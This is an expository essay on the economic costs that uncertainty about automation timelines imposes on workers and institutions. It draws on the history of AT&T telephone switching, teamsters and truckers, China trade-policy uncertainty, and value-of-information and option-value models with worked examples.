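# The costs of uncertain automation timelines to workers and institutions

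## What an automation timeline is and why its date is uncertain

An automation timeline is an estimate of when machines will take over a particular kind of work from people, such as driving trucks or translating contracts. These estimates matter most to people who have to commit years ahead. An eighteen-year-old choosing a trade in 2026 will spend several years learning it and may hope to live on it into the 2070s. Most of that training is wasted if machines take over the work in four years. If that takes forty years, the training will have paid for itself many times, and anyone who avoided the trade out of fear will have needlessly given up a good living.

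In May 2026 the Clark Center, a research center at the University of Chicago's business school, polled a panel of US economists about the effects of AI over the next ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain whether it would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Nearly 70 percent agreed that AI would make the returns to investment in education substantially harder to predict.

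The eighteen-year-old is acquiring what economists call human capital, which means skills and knowledge that take time or money to gain and raise a person's earnings. Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or pay because a machine does the work. Its timing depends on two earlier dates: the capability date, when a machine can first do a task to a usable standard, and the adoption date, when employers use the machine widely enough to change demand for workers. Timeline uncertainty means not knowing when, or whether, the adoption date for a kind of work will come.

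Confusing the two dates can be harmful. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* revisits his prediction. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, so Hinton was not far off about the technology. But radiologists are in short supply, and some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also check the finding against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, tell other people and sign the report. The economist Herbert Simon, by contrast, got the capability date itself wrong in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years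 machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

### From a working demonstration to lost jobs

The capability date is itself hard to forecast. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 could stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Even after a successful demonstration, several other conditions must be met before anyone loses work.

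To automate a job, a machine has to be reliable. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) points out that when a system is right 99 percent of the time, a person often still has to check all of its work. The employer then saves only the difference in cost between doing the job and checking it, which may be small. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to go from promising tests to dependable service. Average test scores are a poor guide to how long it will take a system to become reliable enough, because employers worry about the rare failures.

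Automation also has to cost less, including installation and supervision, than the wages it replaces. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancers in Kenya, concludes that low pay is holding back automation there because the gains do not yet cover a firm's initial costs and risks. Firms in Nairobi can therefore adopt the same software later than firms in New York, and both dates will shift if wages change.

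Regulation can delay the adoption of even a cheap, reliable machine. Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggary. Today licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict which tasks software may legally perform, and it is often unclear who is liable when software makes a serious mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies organized opposition as another possible cause of delay. A court ruling or an election can move an adoption date by years, and measuring the technology would not help predict that change.

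Then firms have to reorganize. Factory owners took more than forty years to redesign their floors around electric power. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found modest effects of generative AI in labor force surveys and administrative records, but larger ones in experiments and on freelancing platforms. The likely explanation, according to the review, is that firms need time to invest, train people and rearrange production. Firms can also move workers to other tasks when a machine takes over part of their job, so adoption may not cause layoffs for a while.

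How many workers a firm still needs after automating depends partly on its customers. Some will refuse to deal with a machine, and others will buy so much more of a cheaper service that the firm needs as many people as before. Extra demand did not protect hand-weavers, whose wages and employment fell sharply once mechanized looms spread. The labor economist David Autor thinks healthcare, education and computer code may be different, because demand for them "appears almost limitless". How far demand will grow is a guess until the price has fallen.

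Some invented figures show how these uncertainties combine. Suppose a machine has just performed a task in a laboratory. Making it reliable will take one to ten years, getting its cost below the wage up to five, winning legal permission one to ten, and reorganizing firms two to fifteen. If each step has to wait for the one before, adoption will take between four and forty years. Overlap would shorten this, since firms can prepare while regulators deliberate. But any step might also fail permanently. If each of the four has a 90 percent chance of ever being completed, and the chances are independent, the machine has only about a 66 percent chance of ever being adopted (0.9 to the fourth power). Independence is a strong assumption, because a much more capable machine might also be easier to trust and install. People who expect rapid change are in effect assuming this.

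### Ninety years of telephone switching

The history of the American telephone network shows how long adoption can lag behind capability. Early telephone companies employed operators to connect each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and several small telephone companies soon adopted it. AT&T, which dominated the industry, did not finish replacing its operators until June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses the company's archives to examine why it took so long.

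AT&T delayed adoption partly because the early machines were not good enough. Its pilot tests in the early 1900s produced neither real savings nor better service, and mechanical switches needed roughly another decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 AT&T began recommending the switches for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. Adoption was slow even if 1917 rather than 1889 counts as the capability date. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of the company's network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the conversion was not complete until 1978.

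Much of the business turned out to depend on the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. Callers asked for exchanges by name, which a numbered dial could not handle until someone thought of printing letters next to the digits. AT&T had to rewire its exchanges, sometimes in new buildings, and issue new handsets and directories. Regulators had to approve any price changes, and customers had to learn to dial, which some resented.

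After AT&T solved these problems, cost still slowed the adoption of mechanical switches. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 45,000 telephones has more than a billion possible connections. Machines helped enormously in a city that size but very little in a village, so AT&T mechanized small exchanges only as they grew or as the equipment improved. In 1940, after two decades of adoption, congressional hearings raised the prospect that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years".

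Software spreads more easily than the heavy equipment that AT&T, a regulated monopoly, installed one exchange at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross do not claim that all technologies spread slowly. Hybrid corn spread quickly where it suited local conditions, and so did antibiotics, because farmers and doctors could use them without changing much else. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the speed of adoption to how many other activities depend on the task that the machine takes over. If they are right, two jobs with equally automatable tasks can be automated decades apart.

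### Who expects what

AI capabilities were advancing quickly in 2026. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations, which take experienced professionals about seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March, as equal to or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. The economist Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of about thirty-five. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he judged that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work the council did then. Many of his friends and former colleagues had reacted badly to an earlier version of this claim.

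None of this gives an adoption date. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output, found rapid improvement across a wide range of tasks, but it emphasizes that it measured neither actual use nor whether use would be profitable. There are three broad views on the timing.

Some people expect AI to improve quickly and employers to adopt it quickly. Tawil puts the AI executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft in this group, along with the economist Anton Korinek. Amodei has spoken of half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappearing within one to five years. People in this group argue that investment and the automation of AI research will keep improving AI's capabilities, and that employers will soon adopt a system that works around the clock for less than a salary. They can also cite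 ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because people can open an account without their employer changing who does what.

Korinek, who now works at Anthropic, has since taken a more agnostic approach. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point in the mildest scenario. In the most extreme, it does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed.

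A second group expects AI capabilities to advance quickly but adoption to be slow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly belong to this group, though they also doubt that reliability is improving as quickly as test scores. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products and getting them adopted, and he and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades. Many economists seem to broadly agree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, with moderate progress meaning that AI could do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. Yet their median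 forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5 percent, close to the recent rate, and they cited slow adoption as one reason.

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects both automation and progress in AI capabilities to be slow. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that firms would profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term, and that very large productivity gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near. In an October exchange collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suspected that they are brittle and will malfunction more as people demand more of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks that further progress needs fundamentally new ideas.

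The GDPval result counts against Acemoglu's view of AI's capabilities but is little evidence about his view of adoption. On adoption, Fortune (2026) reported in August his observation that there is not much sign of wide use beyond coding and that employment in customer service has barely changed. But little change in the labor market in 2026 is consistent with nearly every view. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, for example, diverge almost entirely after 2027.

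Small differences in assumptions can also change a forecast a lot. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, explains that Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula for AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu estimates about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3. Much of Aghion and Bunel's range depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably hand over to it, and nobody knows either yet.

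### Dates and new jobs are separate questions

People who agree about the timeline can still disagree about what happens to employment. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Some optimists who share that view agree with Amodei that highly capable systems will be here soon, but Amodei would bet against new jobs fully making up for the losses. Autor thinks a good outcome is possible if institutions steer the technology well, but he does not forecast one. Korinek and colleagues model the two questions separately, with one input for how widely AI spreads and another for how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI takes over.

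Karger and colleagues asked experts for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then compared the disagreement within each scenario with the disagreement about which scenario would come true. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters differ mainly over whether such AI will arrive. The survey covers national growth, employment and inequality, so it does not measure how much experts disagree about the adoption date for any one occupation.

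The date of automation matters even when new jobs replace the old ones. *Answering the Call of Automation* follows the women who worked as telephone operators while AT&T mechanized over half of the network between 1920 and 1940. Later groups of young women were as likely to have work as earlier ones, because clerical and service jobs grew as switchboard jobs disappeared. But women who were already operators were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paying occupations or to have left the labor force.

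## How the cost of uncertainty differs from the cost of displacement

Many of the AT&T operators who lost jobs or pay to mechanical switches had taken up the work without knowing when dial service would reach their exchange, and some would have chosen other work if they had known. We can isolate the cost of not knowing by comparing this history with an imagined one in which the same switches reach the same exchanges in the same years, but the young women know the dates before they choose an occupation. The cost of timeline uncertainty is how much better off they are, on average, in the imagined history. This excludes the losses the switches would have caused even if the women had known the dates.

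### A career with two possible end dates

Suppose a career pays 20,000 dollars a year more than a person's next best option until year T, when machines take over the work and the extra pay stops. Training costs 150,000 dollars at the start and, for simplicity, takes no time. T is either 4 or 30, with equal chance. The person discounts future income at 5 percent a year, because money received later is worth less than money in hand. If the extra pay arrives evenly through the year, its value in today's dollars is

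(20,000 / 0.05) × (1 − e^(−0.05T)).

That comes to about $72,500 if T is 4 and $310,750 if T is 30, an average of $191,600. The table shows the amounts left after training costs.

| Choice | Machines arrive in year 4 | Machines arrive in year 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | −77,500 | 160,750 | 41,600 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Know the date, then choose | 0 | 160,750 | 80,400 |
| Wait three years, learn the date, then choose | 0 | 125,900 | 63,000 |

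Someone who has to choose today without knowing the date should train, since the average gain is $41,600, but half the time training will turn out to be a mistake that costs $77,500. Someone who knew the date would train only if T were 30, and would gain $80,400 on average. The difference, which economists call the value of perfect information, is about $38,750, or the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost.

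Automation itself costs this person more than not knowing when it will arrive. Suppose the person plans to retire after thirty years, so automation in year 30 does no harm. Without any risk of early automation, the career would be worth 160,750 dollars. A 50% chance of early automation halves that to 80,400 dollars, even for someone who knows the date in advance. Not knowing the date takes off another 38,750 dollars, which is all that a perfect forecast could recover.

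The general formula is

Value of perfect information = E[max over a of V(a, T)] − max over a of E[V(a, T)].

Here a is the choice, V(a, T) is its value if the machines arrive in year T, and E is the average over the possible dates. In the first term the person learns the date and then makes the best choice for it, while in the second they must make one choice for all the dates. For one person choosing alone, the result is never negative, because someone who learns the date can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it. However, news that everyone hears can leave some people worse off.

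Knowing when automation will arrive is valuable only if it could change the person's decision to train. If training cost $50,000, it would pay for itself even in four years, so the person would train whatever the date, while at $350,000 no plausible date would persuade them. At prices in between, not knowing the date can lead to the wrong choice, and the expected loss is largest for someone who is nearly indifferent between training and staying out.

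If the cost of training rose to 200,000 dollars, training would lose 8,400 dollars on average, so the person would stay out and waste nothing on it. But half the time they would give up a career that would have left them 110,750 dollars better off. The value of perfect information would be about 55,400 dollars, more than when they trained and risked wasting the money. This loss is much harder to see than a useless qualification, because someone who avoided a trade that went on to thrive may never find out what they missed. A count of wasted training would also leave it out.

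### Why a certain average date is the wrong comparison

Replacing the two possible dates with their average does not give the cost of uncertainty. If T were certain to be 17, the extra pay would be worth 229,000 dollars, which is 37,400 more than the 191,600 it is worth when T could be 4 or 30. That difference is close to 38,750 dollars only by coincidence.

No forecast can make machines that would arrive in year 4 or year 30 arrive in year 17 instead. The 37,400-dollar gap between the two cases comes from discounting. Moving the arrival from year 17 to year 30 adds thirteen years of extra pay, while moving it to year 4 removes thirteen earlier years, which are worth more. With a discount rate of zero, both cases are worth 340,000 dollars and the gap disappears, but perfect information is still worth 35,000 dollars because the person still regrets training if the machines come in year 4.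 With the original discount rate and a training cost of 50,000 dollars, the gap is still 37,400 dollars, but knowing the date is worth nothing.

### Bad news, risk and unknown odds

People may also avoid an occupation because they expect the machines to arrive soon. Suppose the chance that T is 4 rises from 50 to 90 percent. The extra pay is now worth only about 96,300 dollars on average, so the person stays out. Knowing the date would be worth 16,100 dollars, less than half as much as before. If early arrival were certain, the person would still stay out and the value of perfect information would be zero. An empty training course can therefore mean either that people are very unsure about the occupation's future or that they are quite sure machines will soon take it over.

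Dislike of risk is a separate cost. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing 77,500 dollars or gaining 160,750, even though they would gain on average. Part of the obsolescence rent, the extra pay that draws people into a threatened occupation, may compensate them for this risk. An insurer that charged a fair price could remove the risk by collecting from trainees whose careers last and paying those whose careers end early, so that every trainee was guaranteed 41,600 dollars. But half the trainees would still have spent 150,000 dollars preparing for four years of work, so the 38,750 dollars would still be lost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, makes the same point about a factory owner, who can offset the risk of a price fall by trading futures but is no better off on average for doing so.

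The example also assumes that the person knows the odds, but there are no agreed odds on when machines will take over translation or trucking. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called such situations ambiguous. In one of his thought experiments, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people he asked preferred to bet on the first urn, both when betting on red and when betting on black. No set of probabilities can explain both preferences, since a person who thinks red is less likely in the unknown urn must think black is more likely there. A minority consistently preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

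Ellsberg's explanation was that many people act as if the worst outcomes were "somewhat more likely than their best estimates". Suppose a student's best guess is a 50 percent chance that the machines will arrive early, but she has little confidence in it and acts as if the chance were 70 percent. At those odds, training would lose her about 6,000 dollars on average, so she doesn't train. By her own best guess, it would have gained her 41,600 dollars on average. If someone she trusted persuaded her that the odds were even, she would train, although she would know no more about when the machines will arrive. So a forecast that gives only probabilities can have some value, provided people believe it.

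### When it pays to wait

Now suppose the person can wait three years before choosing, by which time trials of the machines will have revealed the date. If T is 30, they train then and collect the extra pay for the remaining 27 years. Waiting is worth 63,000 dollars on average, a little over 21,000 more than training now. This gain is called the option value of waiting because the person holds something like a stock option, a right to buy later at a set price with no obligation to do so.

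Waiting recovers only part of the money a worker loses by not knowing the date. A worker who waits loses three years of extra pay if the career turns out to be long. Even after the saving from paying for training later, waiting costs $17,400 on average, so learning the date today would be worth only that much to someone who is able to wait.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a general rule for investments that a firm can postpone but not undo. The investor should go ahead only if delay costs more than the expected loss from a mistake, which is the chance that news will reveal a mistake multiplied by its expected size. In the career example, delay costs 17,400 dollars and the expected loss is 38,750 dollars, so the person should wait. The rule holds for people who enjoy risk as well as for those who dislike it.

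Only possible bad news affects the case for waiting. If the later date were year 40 instead of year 30, the career would be more attractive, but the case for waiting would be exactly as strong, because the person would still regret training only if the machines came in year 4. Bernanke also shows that people can put off a choice even when every option is a good one. In his example, firms choose between energy-intensive and energy-saving machines without knowing whether a cartel of energy exporters will survive. Both kinds of machine earn a profit, idle money earns nothing, and the firms are indifferent to risk, yet they may buy neither for a time. If the cartel lasts long enough to look permanent, they spend their accumulated money on energy-saving machines all at once.

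The value of waiting can be large compared with the project. In Pindyck's example, a factory costs 800 dollars and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 dollars now, and next year the price will move permanently to 150 or 50 dollars, with equal chance. At a 10 percent interest rate, building now yields 300 dollars on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields 386. The expected price is 100 dollars throughout, so the 86-dollar gain from waiting does not depend on pessimism about prices. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), where costs and benefits shift continually, simulations with fairly ordinary inputs show that it can be worth waiting until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the theory at book length and emphasize that waiting brings better information, but never complete information.

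Waiting has no option value if the choice is easy to reverse. If the person in the example could use the training in another occupation and recover 77,500 dollars of its cost if automation arrived early, they would have nothing to regret and no reason to wait. Investments that can be resold are often harder to reverse than they seem. Bernanke points out that a market for used machines does not help investors as a group, because the news that makes one owner want to sell also lowers the price that buyers will pay. Workers cannot resell their skills at all, and moving to another employer helps little if every employer is buying the same machine.

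The option value is also zero if the person cannot delay, as Pindyck notes of a firm whose mineral lease is about to expire, or if they would learn nothing useful by delaying. Bernanke found that uncertainty unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision to invest. Uncertainty about automation may often be of this kind. Suppose the machines have a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. Ignoring retirement, the extra pay is worth 20,000 / (0.05 + 0.05), or 200,000 dollars, as if there were no machines and the discount rate were 10 percent. Training now gains the person 50,000 dollars on average. Someone who waits three years and sees no machines faces the same odds as before and has lost three years of extra pay, so it is better to train at once. Knowing the date would still be worth about 28,000 dollars, because the training is a mistake if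 the machines arrive within about nine years.

Uncertainty can have a high cost for people even when they do not delay their decisions at all. If researchers find that students are not putting off their training, they learn that waiting does not seem worthwhile to those students, but very little about how much better the students could have chosen if they had known when automation would arrive.

### A tariff threat that ended while tariffs stayed the same

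These costs are hard to measure because news about the future usually comes with changes in the present. American trade policy toward China provided a partial exception. From 1980 the United States charged Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries, but it had to renew this treatment every year. After the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress voted every year of the 1990s on whether to revoke it, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to do so three times. In 2000, revoking it would have raised the average tariff from 4 percent to 31 percent. The annual threat ended when China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, but the tariffs that Chinese exporters actually paid barely changed.

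Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, examined whether the threat of higher US tariffs had been holding back Chinese exports. A firm that starts exporting has costs it cannot recover if tariffs jump, so the threat gives it a reason to wait. The threatened increase was much larger for some products than for others, and between 2000 and 2005, exports grew faster where it had been larger. Handley and Limão estimate that ending the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by roughly 38 percent, which accounts for more than a third of their growth in those years.

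They also checked other explanations. Exports from the threatened industries to the European Union and Japan did not grow unusually fast, though they should have if Chinese factories had simply improved most in those industries. American imports of the same goods from Taiwan, which joined the organization within weeks of China but had never faced the annual vote, did not grow unusually fast either. Between 1996 and 1999 the size of the threat had no significant effect on export growth. The effect appeared only in industries where firms that had once exported tended to keep exporting, which suggests that starting to export had cost them money they could not recover.

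Ending the threat of a 31 percent tariff reduced uncertainty and also lowered the average tariff exporters expected. To separate the two effects, Handley and Limão calculated what would have happened if the United States had fixed tariffs at that expected average, which was well above 4 percent. Removing the risk accounts for 71 percent of the effect on exports, and the rest comes from locking in tariffs below the average. This split depends on their model and on their estimate of how likely exporters thought a tariff increase was.

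That estimate is in dispute. Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2021) traced the same trade back to the early 1970s in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*. They point out that the products whose tariffs would have risen most upon revocation had also received the biggest cuts in 1980, and that exports took as long as twenty years to complete 90 percent of their response to a cut. Some of the growth after 2001 could therefore have been a delayed response to those earlier cuts. They estimate that the yearly chance of losing the low tariffs peaked at 81 percent in 1981 and had fallen to between 5 and 10 percent by the late 1990s, and that joining the World Trade Organization lowered it by less than two percentage points.

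This account doesn't easily explain the lack of any effect between 1996 and 1999, when a slow reaction should also have been visible. But Alessandria and colleagues, who use data from a much longer period, also conclude that the threat held back trade, mainly in the early 1980s. It seems fairly certain that the threat reduced exports, but much less certain how much of the growth after 2001 came from removing it.

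Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, used monthly records from the years of the annual vote on keeping tariffs low. They found that American importers stocked up before each vote and bought less after the renewal. From this behavior, they infer that importers put the chance of losing the low tariffs at only about 3.2 percent a year, compared with the 13 percent implied by Handley and Limão's estimates. The expected rise in tariffs caused all of the stockpiling, and uncertainty about that rise reduced it, so the surge in imports does not measure uncertainty.

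### What evidence on automation has to establish

A comparable study of automation would need a period when people's beliefs about the adoption date changed but employers kept using the same machines. For example, if applications to train as a translator fall in the year that agencies start using new software, applicants may be reacting to the work available that year. The study would also need to establish when beliefs changed, and the date of a famous product launch may be a poor guide to that, just as 2001 may be a poor guide to when beliefs about Chinese exports changed.

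A study of the cost of uncertainty would have to distinguish uncertainty from pessimism. Suppose experts who had expected machines to take over an occupation in 5 to 40 years now agree on 5. Uncertainty has almost disappeared, but enrollment in training for the occupation will probably collapse. A survey that asks for a single expected date would show only that people had become more pessimistic. Researchers need to ask how likely people think various dates are, and how confident they are in those odds.

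If uncertainty about automation is making people reluctant to train, their reluctance should increase most where the commitment is hardest to undo. It should increase more for a six-year course than for a six-week one, and more for a skill that only one industry uses than for one that many use. Researchers also need a comparison group, such as a similar occupation whose prospects did not change, and records that go back far enough to rule out a delayed reaction to something earlier.

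Even convincing evidence that people respond to uncertainty does not show how much they lose from it. The 38 percent rise in exports reported by Handley and Limão lowered the price of manufactured goods in the United States by only about half a percent. If a third fewer people train for an occupation and machines take it over four years later, those who stayed away chose well. Measuring the loss means comparing what people chose with what they would have chosen if they had known the date of automation, and for most occupations that date is still in the future.

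## Trucking: higher pay and older workers before the machines arrive

Teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons through American cities, could see motor trucks coming for years before trucks took most of their work in the 1920s. Truck drivers now face a similar wait for driverless trucks. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies both groups and calls this wait "anticipatory dread", the period when workers expect demand for their occupation to fall but it has not fallen yet.

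### Pay when an occupation may collapse

Cavounidis and colleagues start with a simple model in which everyone works for two periods, one young and one old. Young people choose between a particular occupation and a fallback job, and they cannot switch later. Young and old workers are equally productive, and pay falls as more people join the occupation. At some point a shock, such as a new machine, permanently reduces demand for workers in the occupation.

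The occupation goes through three stages. At first, nobody expects the shock. In the second stage, anticipatory dread, the shock has not yet arrived, and everyone believes it has the same chance of arriving in each period (a constant hazard rate). In the third stage, the aftermath, the shock has happened and nobody expects further change.

Suppose employers need to attract a young person who would accept 50,000 dollars in each period if the pay were secure. The shock would cut pay to 30,000 dollars, the hazard rate is 30 percent, and a dollar in the second period is worth 0.9 dollars today. Two secure periods are worth 50,000 + 0.9 × 50,000, or 95,000 dollars. The threatened job has to match that, so its pay W before the shock must satisfy

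W + 0.9 × (0.7W + 0.3 × 30,000) = 95,000.

This gives about 53,300 dollars. The extra 3,300 is the obsolescence rent.

If entrants knew the shock would come next period, they would need $68,000 now to make up for earning $30,000 later. If they knew it would come only after they retired, a steady $50,000 would be enough. So workers can demand an obsolescence rent even when they know when the shock will come, and they demand the most when they are sure it will come early.

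Uncertainty adds nothing to the required pay in this model because the workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average pay. The entrants in the example expect to earn an average of about 46,300 dollars in the second period across the two outcomes, and they would still ask for 53,300 now if that average were guaranteed. Cavounidis and colleagues note that workers who dislike risk would react more strongly to uncertainty.

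Not knowing the date is still costly, even for risk-neutral workers. At pay of 53,300 dollars, the entrant in the example gains about 6,300 over a career if pay holds up and loses about 14,700 if it collapses, and the expected gain is zero. An entrant with a private tip about which will happen could enter only if pay will hold up, and would gain about 4,400 on average. The size of the rent does not measure this cost, because the rent is largest when an early collapse is certain and a tip would be worth nothing.

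The predictions about age come from a second version of the model, in which some workers can change jobs when they become old, after seeing whether the shock has arrived. An older outsider who would accept 50,000 dollars can join at around 53,000 without risk, because they will retire before the next shock could hit, while a young entrant might get stuck. During anticipatory dread the occupation should therefore shrink, pay more and grow older. When the shock arrives, both pay and employment should fall. If half of all workers can switch, entrants in the example need only about 52,100 dollars, and if everyone can switch, the rent disappears because nobody has to stay in a collapsed occupation.

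Declining occupations often age even without anticipatory dread, because young people stop joining and older workers stay because their skills are worth little elsewhere. This does not explain why older people would join from outside, so their entry is a useful sign of dread.

### The last years of the teamsters

Thomas Edison said in 1895 that it was "only a question of time" before motors powered the carriages and trucks of every large city, but nobody knew how long that would take. According to calculations in a 1913 Scientific American article, horses could still haul half-ton and two-ton loads further per dollar than gasoline trucks could, though electric trucks did better than either. Trucks also needed good roads, and it was uncertain whether local governments would pay for them. Then the First World War led manufacturers to build trucks in large numbers, and the army sold many of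 them to civilians afterward. Cavounidis and colleagues place the period of anticipatory dread between about 1910 and 1919.

| Year | Teamsters | Registered motor trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 421,983 | about 10,000 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 177,815 | about 3.5 million (in 1929) |

The number of teamsters fell by 17 percent in the 1910s and by half in the 1920s. The decline in the 1910s fits the model, but there were a million trucks by 1920, so some teamsters may have left because they had already lost work. The decline may also have been smaller, since the official census count, which defined teamsters differently, fell by less than 6 percent that decade.

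The ages of the men who became teamsters or left the work are better evidence. Cavounidis and colleagues linked men's records from one census to the next and compared the 1910s with the decade before. For 20-year-olds in other jobs, the chance of being a teamster ten years later fell to about 66 percent of its earlier level. For 20-year-olds who were already teamsters, the chance of still being one fell to about 80 percent. But the oldest men became more likely both to join and to stay. General laborers showed a much weaker age pattern, so a change in older men's job choices across all occupations does not fully explain the result.

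Cavounidis and colleagues used union pay scales from five cities between 1913 and 1931 to compare teamsters with workers who had once earned similar wages, such as carpenters and house painters. By 1919 teamsters' relative pay was 8.1 percent higher than in 1913 to 1916, though the rise was only marginally statistically significant. Their relative pay then fell by 19.8 percent in a single year.

The war could instead explain the rise in pay, since armies and their suppliers needed goods hauled. Cavounidis and colleagues found that railroad tonnage was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. That counts against a general freight boom, but the evidence is indirect because teamsters worked mostly within cities. The timing is also a problem for the dread explanation, because pay began to rise only in 1917, several years into the supposed period of dread. There are no comparable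 figures for 1901 to 1912 to show whether it had risen before.

NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024) summarizes an earlier version of the research, which also covered dressmakers and hat makers. The proportion of young women in those trades fell between 1900 and 1910. Employment halved over the next decade as department stores sold more ready-made clothing.

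Among teamsters who left for other work in the 1920s, 13 percent of men aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5 percent of men aged 56 to 65. Driverless trucks will also create jobs, but not driving jobs.

### Occupations at risk from computers

Cavounidis and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in 301 American occupations between 2005 and 2019. To measure the threat, they used a well-known set of estimates from 2013 by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who rated how likely computers were to take over each occupation. Compared with an occupation rated at no risk, one rated as certain to be computerized had

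- employment growth that was 3.5 percentage points lower per year
- earnings growth that was 0.37 percentage points higher per year
- an average age that rose by about 0.9 years more over the whole period.

Rising earnings suggest that workers were staying away. If employers had simply needed fewer workers, earnings should have fallen along with employment. To exclude occupations that computers had already hurt, Cavounidis and colleagues repeated the analysis with 152 occupations that grew between 2005 and 2013 and did not shrink much afterward. The gap in employment growth narrowed to 2 points a year. The gap in earnings growth narrowed to 0.22 points a year, or about 3 percent over fourteen years.

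This earnings gap is small and depends on how it is measured. After adjusting for workers' age, education and other characteristics, it is no longer statistically significant over the full period, although it remains large from 2013 onward. Minimum wage increases could also explain the gap in the later years. Several states were raising their minimum wages at the time, and Frey and Osborne rated many low-paid jobs as high-risk, so pay in those jobs could have risen even if workers had not considered the risk of automation.

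### Fewer new truck drivers in their thirties

Cavounidis and colleagues studied today's truckers by comparing men's job changes in 2015 to 2018 with those in 2005 and 2006, using a monthly household survey. They measured trucking against occupations that exchange workers with it but face little risk from computers, such as cooks and construction managers. Relative to those occupations, far fewer men between 30 and 45 became truck drivers. More older men did, except those close to retirement, and drivers aged 46 to 56 became more likely to stay.

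Men of 30 and under do not fit the model, which predicts that the youngest workers will be the most reluctant to enter trucking. Their entry into trucking changed about as much as their entry into the comparison occupations. This may be because trucking is fairly easy to leave. A commercial license takes only weeks to earn, so a 25-year-old can drive for a while without committing to it as a career. If so, the obsolescence rent in trucking should be small too. Cavounidis and colleagues found the data on truckers' pay and employment too mixed to support conclusions, and they think it is too early to say definitively that anticipatory dread has begun.

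*End of the Road?* (Salman 2025) examines how truckers react to robotaxis. Waymo began public trials of its driverless taxis near Phoenix in 2017 and in San Francisco in 2021. Robotaxis don't take work from long-haul truckers, but people who see them may conclude that driverless trucks are closer than they thought. In California, heavy-truck licenses normally make up about 2.8 percent of all driving licenses. In zip codes where Waymo started operating, that share fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point relative to other zip codes in the same county. The drop is surprisingly large, and because Waymo chose where to operate, those neighborhoods may have been losing truckers for other reasons.

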